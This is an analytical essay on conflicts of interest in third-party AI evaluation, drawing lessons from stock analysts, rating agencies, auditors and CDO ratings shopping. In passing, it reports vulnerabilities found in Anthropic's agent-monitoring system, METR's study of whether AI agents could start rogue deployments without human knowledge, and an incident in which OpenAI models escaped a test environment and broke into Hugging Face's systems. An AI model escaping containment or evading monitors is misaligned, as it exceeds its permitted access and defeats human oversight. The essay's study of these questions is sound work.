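# Conflicts of interest in third-party AI evaluation and what financial regulation learned

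## External AI evaluators and the financial gatekeepers they resemble

Third-party AI evaluation is the testing of an AI system, or the review of its developer's safety claims, by an organisation outside the developer. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind still do most of the testing of their own models. They publish results in system cards, documents that accompany a model and describe its capabilities and risks. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that 68% of the 519 evaluations in 75 such cards were internal. When a developer brings in an external evaluator, it usually chooses the organisation, controls what that organisation can see and sometimes pays for the work. Any of these arrangements can give the evaluator a reason to judge the developer leniently.

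*Securities Research* (2012), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, uses "conflict of interest" to mean any situation in which financial or personal considerations could reasonably interfere with an analyst's independence. It adds that a conflict does not by itself prove bias. The report is about stock analysts, who, like credit rating agencies and company auditors, judge companies whose money reaches them directly or indirectly. Since 2002, regulators have tried many ways of keeping such judgements honest. How much of that experience applies to AI evaluators depends on what they do and how their position differs from that of these financial gatekeepers.

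### What external evaluators do

Much of the outside work is capability testing. An evaluator measures how far a model gets on tasks in, say, biology or hacking, to learn whether it could help someone do serious harm. Some tests also measure inclination, such as whether a model tends to deceive its users. In red-teaming, the evaluator tries to break the safeguards. The target can also be a company's internal system. In March 2026 a staff member of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent three weeks red-teaming part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, count this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, meaning that the evaluator works inside the company with access close to an employee's.

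An evaluator can also review the developer's own risk report. METR did this for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by two Claude models, examining the company's method, test results and description of the safeguards.

An audit is broader still. Most of the later discussion starts from the definition Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues give in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), in which an outside party checks whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true and measures its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information". By "frontier" they mean general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best available. The audit covers the whole company, including how it guards its models against theft, uses them internally and makes safety decisions. They also propose four levels of assurance, ranging from one where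 the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides to one where it can rule out serious deception by the company. They place METR's sabotage review among the first audits at the lowest level and judge the top two levels not yet feasible.

The organisations that do this work fall into four main kinds:

- **Nonprofits** include METR, SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, and Transluce, which studies what happens inside models.
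- **Commercial firms** include Irregular and Gray Swan, which specialise in security and in resistance to misuse. Large consultancies are arriving too: Anthropic has partnered with Accenture to set up a full evaluation practice, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*.
- **Leaderboard operators** publish rankings or scores for many models at once. Arena ranks models by which answers people prefer, and Stanford's HELM scores them on a standard set of tests.
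- **Government institutes** include the UK AI Security Institute, with over 100 technical staff, and the smaller US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both have tested models before release.

### Developer, evaluator and relying party

Besides the developer and the evaluator, every external evaluation involves a relying party, who acts on the findings. This may be a business choosing a model, an insurer pricing a policy, an investor, a regulator or the general public. The relying party usually cannot check the product for itself. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes AI capability as what economists call a credence good, because buyers cannot directly assess its quality and have to rely on published scores instead.

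The people who need an evaluator's findings rarely commission them, partly because these people are many and scattered. Once an evaluator publishes a finding, everyone can use it, so each customer does better to wait for another to pay. A bigger obstacle is that only the developer can give outsiders access to an unreleased model or its internal records, so the developer can decide who gets it. Kalkar and colleagues observe that developers largely control what evaluators assess, who runs the tests, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results.

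The law hasn't given relying parties much of a say either. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and lead author of the auditing paper, complained in January 2026 that nobody was forcing the companies to work with outside experts. Illinois has since passed a law that requires annual audits of large developers, but the developer still hires the auditor. Government institutes are a partial exception, since taxpayers fund them and the state is a relying party, but they too have depended on developers' consent for early or deep access.

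### Three financial gatekeepers

Legal scholars call a private party in the evaluator's position a gatekeeper, because others rely on its judgement before they trust a company or a product. The law professor John Coffee, in *Understanding Enron*, describes gatekeepers as "reputational intermediaries", professionals who stake their reputations on the information they vouch for. In theory, a gatekeeper with many clients should never risk its reputation to please one of them.

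**Stock analysts.** Sell-side analysts work for brokerage firms and publish reports on listed companies, ending in a recommendation such as buy, hold or sell. Brokerages usually do not charge for these reports, according to *Analyzing Analyst Recommendations*, a guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They earn commissions when clients trade, and they can earn more from investment banking, for example by selling new shares for the companies their analysts cover. After the boom in internet shares of the late 1990s, investigators alleged that bankers influenced analysts' pay and implicitly promised favourable research to prospective clients. At one point analysts were issuing 35 buy recommendations for every sell. Ten large firms settled with the authorities in 2003. Economists still disagree about the harm. Some cited by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) argue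 that share prices already allowed for the analysts' optimism, while one study found that the biased advice moved wealth from individual investors to institutions. Both could be true if professionals discounted the advice and individual investors believed it.

**Credit rating agencies.** A rating agency grades bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, with AAA as the top grade. Before the crash of 1929, the agencies sold subscriptions to investors. In 1970 they switched to the issuer-pays model, in which the party selling the bond pays for its rating, as a US Senate subcommittee recounts in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011). Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), the two largest agencies, later gave AAA ratings to securities built from home loans, and from July 2007 they cut the vast majority of those ratings to junk. A federal inquiry called the agencies' failures "essential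 cogs in the wheel of financial destruction", though four of its members dissented from the report, as Rusch notes in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*. S&P responded that it had failed to foresee the housing slump and that its downgrades reflected the slump without causing it, according to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a 'key cause' of the financial crisis*. Outsiders may not be able to tell from a wrong rating whether the agency made an honest mistake or compromised its standards.

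An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are reliable. The company pays for this opinion, which shareholders and lenders use. The 2001 collapse of Enron, an American energy company, discredited this arrangement. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from the company for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues, and so had to audit work it had helped design. Coffee told Multinational Monitor (2002) that the auditors withdrew their approval only about a month before Enron failed, when they decided that three years of earnings needed restating. In October 2001, 16 of the 17 stock analysts who covered Enron still rated it a buy or strong buy.

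Andersen's conduct at Enron is hard to reconcile with the theory that concern for reputation keeps auditors honest. Knowledge at Wharton reports that Andersen had 2,300 audit clients and revenue of $9 billion, and that Enron paid it $100 million. Even on that higher figure, Enron supplied about one percent of the firm's revenue, so Andersen should have been willing to lose it. But a client that small to the firm can still make up most of one partner's career. Brundage and colleagues point to incentives inside the firm, which favoured keeping the client satisfied.

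### Separation, rotation and assignment

Three remedies for such conflicts recur in the debate. Separation keeps evaluation apart from any business that gains from a favourable result. The 2003 settlement, for example, made the firms physically separate their research and investment banking departments. Rotation limits how long one evaluator, or one lead person, may serve the same client, so a developer might have to replace its evaluator every few years. Assignment has a third party choose the evaluator, either at random or by published rules. Kalkar and colleagues, for instance, want the administrator of a common fund to pick the panel that reviews a disputed finding.

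### How far the comparison holds

External AI evaluators closely resemble financial gatekeepers in structure. Brundage and colleagues compare a system card to a company's financial statements, and a developer's safety and security measures to internal financial controls. In both cases, outsiders cannot verify the document without confidential information, and they rely on a verifier they did not choose. A leaderboard, like a credit rating, reduces a complicated product to a grade. A firm that sells developers both evaluations and advice is in roughly the same position as Arthur Andersen, which was both auditor and consultant to Enron.

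Investors tend to believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, but the auditor offers only reasonable assurance. A customer who reads that an outside body tested a model may likewise assume that the model is safe.

The comparison is weakest in how far later events show whether a judgement was right. A borrower repays or defaults, and a company whose accounts were wrong may have to restate them. US companies restated their earnings an average of 49 times a year from 1990 to 1997 and 156 times in 2000, which Coffee took as a sign that auditors had been ignoring problems. Because credit ratings can be checked against defaults, the Senate subcommittee could propose that the SEC rank rating agencies by accuracy (Insurance Journal, 2011).

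Such a ranking seems hard to build for AI evaluators today. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, and no such weapon appears. The evaluator may have been right, or nobody may have tried. A correct warning can also leave no evidence if the developer fixes the fault before release. The system may change within weeks of the test, whereas financial accounts describe a year that is over. Incidents do sometimes provide evidence, as in 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But a few incidents are a weak basis for scoring an evaluator's record, and without a record, a gatekeeper's reputation depends little on its accuracy.

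AI evaluators also lack settled methods. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, noted in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that AI audits had no consensus standards. Two years later, Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators still used different threat models and scoring rules, often without stating what would count as a failure. Progress in AI makes it harder to settle on methods. Anthropic wrote that its Mythos Preview model "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations", a remark that *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) quotes to explain why evaluators must fall back on noisier, real-world tasks. These tasks leave more to judgement, which makes it difficult to tell an honest difference of opinion from catering, where an evaluator loosens its standard to keep a client.

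Evaluators are also in short supply. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, with perhaps 21 to 50 of them at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research, which specialises in testing for deception. Kahn reports that developers often lure away skilled people with lucrative offers. Rotation and assignment both require a supply of other competent evaluators, and for some specialised tests there may be hardly any. An evaluator of frontier models has only a handful of developers to work with, whereas Andersen could have lost Enron and kept over two thousand other clients.

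Access is the difference that matters most for choosing a remedy. Even an analyst whom a listed company dislikes can read its public filings. An unreleased AI model sits on its developer's servers, and most evaluators who get in early can only send it questions and read its answers, typically for a few weeks at most and often for days. Charnock and colleagues note that even the evaluators from METR and Redwood Research who worked inside OpenAI's offices after the Hugging Face incident could not query the model involved. Changing who pays evaluators would not remove their dependence on developers, because even an evaluator funded entirely by charitable grants needs the developer's goodwill to see the next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that this dependence alone may press an evaluator to soften its findings.

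## Listing the ties between a developer and its evaluator

Access is only one of the ties between an evaluator and a developer. Anyone who commissions an evaluation or decides whether to believe one should list all the ties before judging which matter. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists fees, regular contracts from a single company, shares in the developer and later jobs there. Critics have since added friendships, shared offices, donors' investments and a shared outlook on risk.

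### How a tie affects a finding

An evaluator sometimes holds something back because a harsh report could jeopardize its next contract or early access to the next model. METR has described mild forms of this in its own work. In February and March 2026, it assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that the need for good relations with the companies influenced the design of the exercise and smaller decisions along the way. Any company could leave without public notice. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment".

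It is normal to leave out a claim one can't defend, but readers don't know what METR left out, so they can't tell whether a team with no relationships to protect would have made the same choices. METR stands by its conclusions, which were unflattering. It found that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not highly robust ones.

This pressure is stronger when the evaluator has more to lose. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, says that losing official relations with developers would disappoint Redwood but not threaten its existence. The same loss would threaten the existence of an organisation whose main work is testing unreleased models.

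A tie can also change what an evaluator believes. In motivated judgement, people give more weight to evidence for the conclusion that suits them, without noticing. Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman studied this in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010) by assigning people to a side and then asking them to value a company. People's valuations favoured their own side even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements also matched their public statements, which suggests that they believed their biased figures. Koivula and Tlaie cite research on real audits in which financial incentives likewise tilted findings in management's favour.

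AI testing requires judgment, even though much of it looks more mechanical than valuing a company. Evaluators have to decide how long to keep trying to get a dangerous answer out of a model, and whether a half-finished cyberattack counts as a success. If they bias these decisions without noticing, penalties for dishonesty will do little to stop them, and an evaluator's sincere assurance that it is independent will be weak evidence.

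### Fees, free access and other business

Fees are the easiest tie to find. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, aims to charge its industry partners at least as much as consultants would, according to its *Support us* page. It puts any profits mainly into its public research, so some of that research relies on continued industry business. OpenAI, for instance, paid for FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that Epoch built to test models. Epoch promises to disclose its sponsorship and data access agreements with industry.

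A client should compare the size of a fee with the evaluator's total income, since the amount means little by itself. The Enron case is a reason to also ask how much the fee matters to the person in charge of the work.

Free access and computing credits can support an evaluator much as cash does. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens", which are the units of text by which developers meter the use of their models. It needs some access to test a developer's model, and there is nothing suspicious about the developer providing that. But METR also uses the tokens for its own research and engineering. If a developer withdrew them, METR would have to find money for work that may be unrelated to that developer.

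METR's description of its funding does not put a value on the tokens. By contrast, the *Financial Transparency* page of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists subscriptions to OpenAI's products as a non-cash donation and estimates their value at $120,000. With such a figure, an outsider can at least compare the gift with the organisation's budget.

Some evaluators also sell other products. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* discusses companies that curate data for AI and have begun ranking models with their own hidden tests, written and marked by their own experts. Keeping the questions secret stops developers from training on them, but it also stops outsiders from checking them, which matters more if the company sells training data to the developers it ranks. A developer that buys the data may score higher without building a better model, because the same experts wrote the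 training examples and the test. Large consultancies such as Accenture raise a similar problem, since they may hope to sell a developer many services besides evaluation.

### Shares held by staff and donors

An evaluator who owns shares in a developer loses money if a bad report lowers the share price. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should neither hold equity in the company nor depend on it financially or operationally. This rule may exclude people with useful experience. Koivula and Tlaie point out that some evaluators will come from AI companies and that former employees usually have to wait before they can sell their shares. Someone who left a developer last year might therefore know its systems well and still have most of their savings in its shares.

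An evaluator who gives away shares in a developer may still have a financial interest in it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, imagines a founder who gives his shares to his sister, leaves the company and sets up an organisation that evaluates it. During the evaluation, his sister offers him a job with equity equal to what he gave up. Bak-Coleman uses this example to criticise AEF-1, the minimum conditions for independent evaluation set by the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations. AEF-1 covers employment, but Bak-Coleman argues that it omits recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and is too lenient about family and friends.

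The evaluating organisation can also be an investor. Epoch AI keeps part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks within a diversified portfolio. This gives it a financial interest in the industry more than in any one developer. The effect on any single finding is hard to predict, because a report that hurts one company may help another in the portfolio. A stake in a developer's competitor could even make an evaluator too harsh on that developer. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a developer's competitor but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them.

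A more distant tie exists when an evaluator's donors own shares in the developer. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021 and is the main funder behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, on whose recommendations METR has received some of its money. Donors with such stakes might stop supporting an evaluator that damaged their investment, or might simply have less to give if the developer's value fell. Either effect requires a report serious enough to move the value of a very large company, so this tie probably matters little in routine testing. It could matter a great deal in the rare case where an evaluator thinks a developer should stop. According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1 does not require donors to reveal their stakes in AI companies, so a client has to ask.

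### How concentrated the funding is

When an evaluation field has fewer donors, an evaluator that loses one has a harder time replacing it. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of these evaluations, 68% were internal, leaving about 166 external ones, or roughly two per card. The same outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate.

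The study also tested whether funding was more concentrated than it would be if funders and evaluators were paired at random. Random pairing would produce some concentration, because a few funders would happen to support several evaluators. The actual concentration was significantly greater, with a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources repeatedly funding the evaluations. The map includes only ties that evaluators and funders disclose, so it may miss some of the ties that a relying party would most like to know about.

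Concentration is not evidence of bias, because funders may have picked the few organisations able to do the work, and many funders are foundations or governments with no product to protect. Measuring bias directly would require comparing what funded and unfunded evaluators conclude about the same model, given the same access and time. That is difficult because the average card cites only about two outside evaluations, which may cover quite different risks. The map therefore shows where influence is possible, while the evidence that conflicts of interest distort judgement comes mainly from auditing and psychology.

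### Jobs, friendships and offices

People in this field move between developers, donors and evaluators. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives the example of Page Hedley, who runs an organisation called Guidelight. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds are among METR's supporters. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator.

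A past job does not show which way someone leans, and former employees can be a company's sharpest critics. Hedley's career includes a developer, whereas Dattani's two roles connect two evaluators. A link between evaluators matters when a client hires two of them to get independent opinions.

The prospect of a future job at a developer may influence an evaluator's staff more than a past job there. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, has written that METR needs staff who might otherwise work at frontier developers, and that it has to compete with those developers' rapidly rising pay. Developers would therefore often like to hire an evaluator's employees, and an employee who hopes for an offer has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. A one-off declaration of past employers would not reveal this tie.

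Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, requires staff who investigate grants to disclose family, romantic partners, close friends and previous employers where these overlap with their work. They must also list mentors, people they mentor and anyone who supports them financially, and update the list every year. An evaluator could use nearly the same form, adding any current job discussions and any office its staff share with a developer's employees. Because some of this information is private, staff may answer more honestly if only a conflicts officer sees the list than if it is public.

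### A shared outlook on risk

Evaluators with no personal or financial connection to a developer may still agree with it about which dangers deserve attention. Kalkar and colleagues warn that independent evaluation is exposed to "industry and ideological capture" because it relies on the goodwill of a few companies. They argue that recent US laws and bills concentrate on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models and neglect harms that depend on how a particular business uses AI. The same model might draft emails in one office and screen job applicants in another, and only the second use may need an independent check. Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to decide which risks to regulate and evaluators to apply the criteria. They work for evaluation organisations themselves, so they may have their own interest in a broader market for evaluation.

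Critics disagree about which way the shared outlook biases evaluators. In a hostile post on X, Bass (2026) calls the field an "ideological monoculture" that spreads alarm about AI. The essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that evaluators assume companies may keep developing AI until somebody proves a specific system dangerous, which puts the burden of proof on the public. The two complaints are partly compatible, because an evaluator can search very hard for signs of catastrophe and still assume that development should continue in the meantime.

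Disclosure helps less with this tie than with the others, because people rarely think of their own view of risk as a conflict of interest. A client can learn more from what the evaluator chose not to test.

| Tie | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Fees | What share of the evaluator's income comes from this developer, and how much does the lead evaluator's pay or promotion depend on it? |
| Free access and credits | What would they have cost, and which of them go beyond what this evaluation needs? |
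| Other business | What else does the evaluator, or its parent company, sell to the developer or hope to sell? |
| Staff equity | Does anyone on the team, or in their close family, hold shares or options in the developer or a competitor? |
| Donors' equity | Who are the largest donors, how much do they give, and do they hold stakes in the developer? |
| Jobs, friendships and offices | Who has worked for the developer, is discussing a job there, or shares a home or office with its staff? |
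| Shared outlook | Which risks did the evaluator leave out, and who made that decision? |

### METR as a test case

METR refuses some of these ties and discloses others. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it no longer takes donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. In an earlier fundraising appeal, Barnes said METR was open to gifts from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. Barnes listed this policy and free model access among METR's "conflicting incentives".

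METR is now funded mainly by donations. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED, and its other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Governments also contribute, through the AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 METR reported that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. Its backers are varied, but the list gives no amounts, so readers can't tell whether METR could afford to lose its largest donor. Outsiders also can't expect to see everything. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that the organisation's confidentiality policy covers funding and relationships with developers, and sorts information into six levels from public to internally siloed.

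Bass alleges that METR depends financially on Anthropic's success. He claims that Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, holds more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock and is the main funder of the network around METR. Moskovitz did invest in Anthropic's first funding round, but the size of the foundation's current holding needs better evidence than a polemical post. US private foundations have to list their investments in their annual tax returns, so the figure could be checked there. METR's list of supporters does not name Good Ventures, though the list is incomplete and some of the money passes through pooled funds. Even if the stock figure is right, Bass would need evidence of how much of the foundation's money reaches METR, and on what conditions, to show that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll".

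The personal ties are better documented, because METR disclosed them. It has said that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some developers' staff. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) credits METR for its candour but thinks the disclosure understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as conflicted. Gyges argues that if the same rule applied to METR employees who deal with Anthropic, METR would probably have to withdraw.

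METR now reviews Anthropic's risk reports and has a team with employee-like access to the company, so its claim not to be an auditor is less convincing than it once was. An earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, says that nobody should consider METR to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, because its work on them consisted of informal pilots and research collaborations under nondisclosure agreements.

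In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that none of the staff it surveyed believed Claude Opus 4.6 met the threshold of being able to replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) states that this was inaccurate. Five participants had at first given less reassuring answers, and one of the 16 never directly said that the model fell short, even after Anthropic followed up. METR classed the error as a significant issue and expected Anthropic to correct it. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but did not, and it removed nothing from the text. METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide.

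METR can evidently contradict Anthropic in public, whatever friendships its staff have. But that criticism concerned the description of a survey, which a developer can correct in a sentence with little harm to itself. A finding that Anthropic should delay a profitable model would be a much harder test of the relationship. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and only as much authority as Anthropic allows it, and nothing in the record refutes either objection.

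Withdrawal would also have a drawback, because few people can do this work. A narrower rule would bar METR's staff from evaluating companies where they have close friends or partners, but let their colleagues continue. That might work for a large accounting firm, but it is awkward for a few dozen people who share a building with some of those friends. METR's current policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports.

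Until stricter rules exist, a relying party can give an evaluator's ties to the developer more weight in some parts of a report than in others. The survey error is easy to assess, because METR laid out the answers behind it. But an overall judgement of risk may rest on evidence that METR saw and the public did not, a practice that Shlegeris calls "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an accusation. Readers then have to trust the evaluator's judgement, so its ties should count for more.

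## What happened when issuers chose their rating agency

The ties described so far can bias a single evaluator. When the party being evaluated can choose among several evaluators, the published result may mislead even if all of them are honest. The ratings of mortgage securities before 2008 are the best-documented case.

A bank made these securities by pooling many loans and selling claims on the pool in layers called tranches. Losses fell on the lowest tranche first. If a pool was worth $100 million and the lower tranches made up $25 million of it, buyers of the top tranche lost nothing until losses exceeded $25 million. A mortgage-backed security pools home loans. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) pools other debts, which before the crash were often mortgage-backed securities. Typically 70% to 85% of such a deal was rated AAA, according to *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and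 Dlugosz, 2010).

A rating agency decided how large the AAA tranche could be by estimating how likely the debts were to default and how likely they were to default together. The second estimate mattered a great deal because a pool of thousands of loans will lose close to the average amount if borrowers get into trouble independently, but if they all depend on house prices, many can default at once and the losses can reach the AAA tranche.

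### How a deal got its AAA

Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, and Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, describe how banks obtained ratings for CDOs:

1. The bank drafted the deal. The agencies let banks use their rating software for free, so the bank often knew the likely result before it asked for a rating.
2. It sent the terms to a business manager at one or more agencies, who passed them to the analysts. The bank had often not bought all the assets yet, so the analysts worked from a projected pool.
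3. The bank and the analysts discussed the assumptions. The agencies did not compare notes with each other, but the banker could tell one agency selectively what another had indicated.
4. If the proposed rating was too low, the bank could argue for a higher one or change the deal, for instance by shrinking the AAA tranche. It could also pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency, and investors would not see the rating it had abandoned.
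5. The bank published the ratings it wanted and sold the tranches. The sale usually depended on this, because the prospectus named the minimum ratings that the deal had to receive.

An agency typically earned its full fee only if the bank used its rating. It also had few potential clients. In a sample of subprime mortgage deals that the SEC examined, 12 banks and other arrangers accounted for 80% of the business. For CDOs built from such deals, 11 arrangers accounted for 92%.

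Eric Kolchinsky, who managed a team at Moody's, told the federal inquiry into the crisis that he was able to refuse only one particularly questionable deal. The banker took the deal to another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted. Gary Witt, another former Moody's manager, said banks used the threat of dropping an agency as leverage in disagreements.

### Shopping among honest evaluators

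Kolchinsky's banker was shopping for ratings, which means asking several evaluators for a judgement and publishing only the most favourable one. Suppose a product deserves a score of 70 and needs 80 to pass, and each evaluator is unbiased but makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10. A single evaluator will then pass the product 16% of the time.

Now the seller asks three evaluators with independent errors and publishes only the highest score. Each fails the product with probability 0.841. All three fail it with probability 0.841³, or about 0.60, so the product passes about 40% of the time.

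| Evaluators asked | Chance that the highest score reaches 80 | Expected highest score | Chance that the average score reaches 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 70 | 16% |
| 3 | 40% | 78.5 | 4% |
| 5 | 58% | 81.6 | 1% |

With five evaluators, the expected published score is above the pass mark, even though every evaluator is honest. The last column shows the result if the seller must publish every score and readers take the average. In that case, hiring more evaluators improves accuracy and makes a false pass rarer. A reader who sees only the highest score could still subtract about 8.5 points if they knew the seller had asked three evaluators, but sellers who shop for scores have no reason to disclose how many they asked.

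Shopping helps the seller most when honest evaluators disagree widely. If the standard deviation in the example is 5 instead of 10, the best of three scores passes only 7% of the time. Shopping also helps less when evaluators use similar methods, because they tend to make the same mistakes. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the expected best of three scores falls from 78.5 to 76.

*Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), by the economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp, offers a theory of how ratings become inflated even when agencies report truthfully. In the model, issuers pick the best of several ratings, and some investors pay too much because they don't allow for this selection. Issuers gain more from shopping when a security is complex, because it is harder to assess and truthful ratings of it vary more. Agencies nearly agree about a simple bond, so its issuer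 gains little.

### When it pays to cater

Shopping works even if evaluators keep to their standards, whereas catering means loosening them. If an evaluator in the example quietly lowered its pass mark to 75, the product would pass 31% of the time instead of 16%. If three evaluators did so and the seller could shop among them, the product would get at least one pass 67% of the time.

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, model a rating agency's temptation to inflate ratings. An investment is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one never defaults, and a bad one defaults with probability *p*. The agency receives a private signal of the investment's quality, which is correct with probability *e*. It then proposes a rating, which the issuer sees before deciding whether to buy it. No issuer buys a bad rating, so the agency earns its fee, *f*, only when it proposes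 a good one.

Suppose the signal is bad. An honest agency earns nothing. A dishonest one proposes a good rating and collects *f*, but if the investment defaults, investors discover the lie and ignore the agency from then on, which costs it future profits worth *R*. Given the bad signal, the investment really is bad with probability *e*, and it then defaults with probability *p*. The agency therefore gains by inflating the rating whenever

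*f* > *e* × *p* × *R*.

Suppose an agency's reputation is worth ten fees and its signals are right 80% of the time. If a quarter of bad investments default, a lie costs the agency two fees on average, so honesty pays. In a boom, when perhaps only a tenth of them default, the expected cost falls to 0.8 of a fee and the agency does better by lying.

The fee can also rise in a boom. Bolton and colleagues assume that some investors take ratings at face value, such as pension fund managers whose pay depends little on how their investments perform. The more such investors there are, the more a good rating is worth to the issuer, and the more the agency can charge for it. An important client has a similar effect because the agency has more business to lose.

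Competition does not solve the problem in this model. A second agency could give investors more information, but it also gives the issuer another place to shop for a favorable rating, and under a wide range of conditions the market works better with a single agency. The model may even overstate the power of reputation, because it assumes that investors can always tell after a default whether the agency lied, which Bolton and colleagues admit is "somewhat extreme".

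### Evidence from CDOs and bonds

Shopping and catering should have produced different patterns in how tranches performed. If issuers shopped but the agencies kept to their standards, a tranche with two AAA ratings had met the standards of two agencies, so it should have performed better than a tranche with one. If the agencies loosened their standards to cater to issuers, the second rating was little additional evidence of quality.

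Griffin and colleagues tested for ratings shopping, in which issuers choose the agency that offers the most favorable rating, using 2,790 CDOs from 1997 to 2007. Of the AAA tranches rated by Moody's or S&P, 84.7% by value were rated by both, and the two agencies almost always agreed. Investors accepted lower yields on tranches with both ratings. Yet those tranches defaulted more often than tranches rated AAA by only one agency, which is the opposite of what shopping alone would predict.

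The two agencies typically approved AAA tranches of identical size, which was also suspicious because their assumptions differed. Griffin and colleagues obtained the assumptions each agency had used for 716 CDOs. On the same deal, the agencies' estimates of the probability of default differed by 30.3% on average, and their estimates of default correlation by 57.2%. In a common model, these differences would have changed the size of the AAA tranche by 10.5%.

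The agencies closed the gap by adjusting their models' results. When Moody's assumptions supported an AAA tranche 10% larger than S&P's did, S&P raised its own figure by about 7%. In the reverse case, Moody's raised its figure by 3.5%. Griffin and colleagues call their regressions only approximations of how the agencies interacted. Larger adjustments predicted more downgrades. If S&P's analysts had made the adjustments for good reasons that the model left out, the adjusted deals should have held up well.

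Griffin and Tang found the same pattern in 916 CDOs rated by one large agency. They compared the share of each deal that the agency's model would allow as AAA with the share that got the grade. The agency approved a larger share than its model allowed in 84% of cases, and the average adjustment was 12.1 percentage points. Adjustments were largest for the deals with the smallest AAA share under the model. In the lowest fifth, the model allowed 42.6% and the agency approved 69.4%. Neither the CDO manager's experience nor protections such as insurance explained the adjustments.

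Griffin and Tang also found that the agency broke its own rule about how much default risk an AAA tranche could carry. The published version of their study (2012) reports that before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's standard for AA, the next grade down. When both the adjustments and the looser standard are accounted for, the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB, the lowest grade above junk.

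S&P denied any misconduct, and its president, Deven Sharma, told Congress in October 2008 that the SEC had found no evidence that S&P compromised its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang conceded in a 2009 draft that the direct evidence of mishandling was mainly a few embarrassing emails among more than two million. But analysts can make small concessions on each deal without anyone recording a decision to do so. In 2011, the US Senate subcommittee that investigated the crisis concluded that Moody's and S&P had weakened their standards as they competed for business.

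Matthias Efing and Harald Hau found in *Structured Debt Ratings* (2015) that agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more securitisation business, after controlling for credit risk and differences between issuers. The effect was larger for very complex deals and during the credit boom, as both theories would predict. Such a study can't show what any analyst intended, but the result is hard to explain by honest error alone, because honest mistakes should not depend on how much business a client brings.

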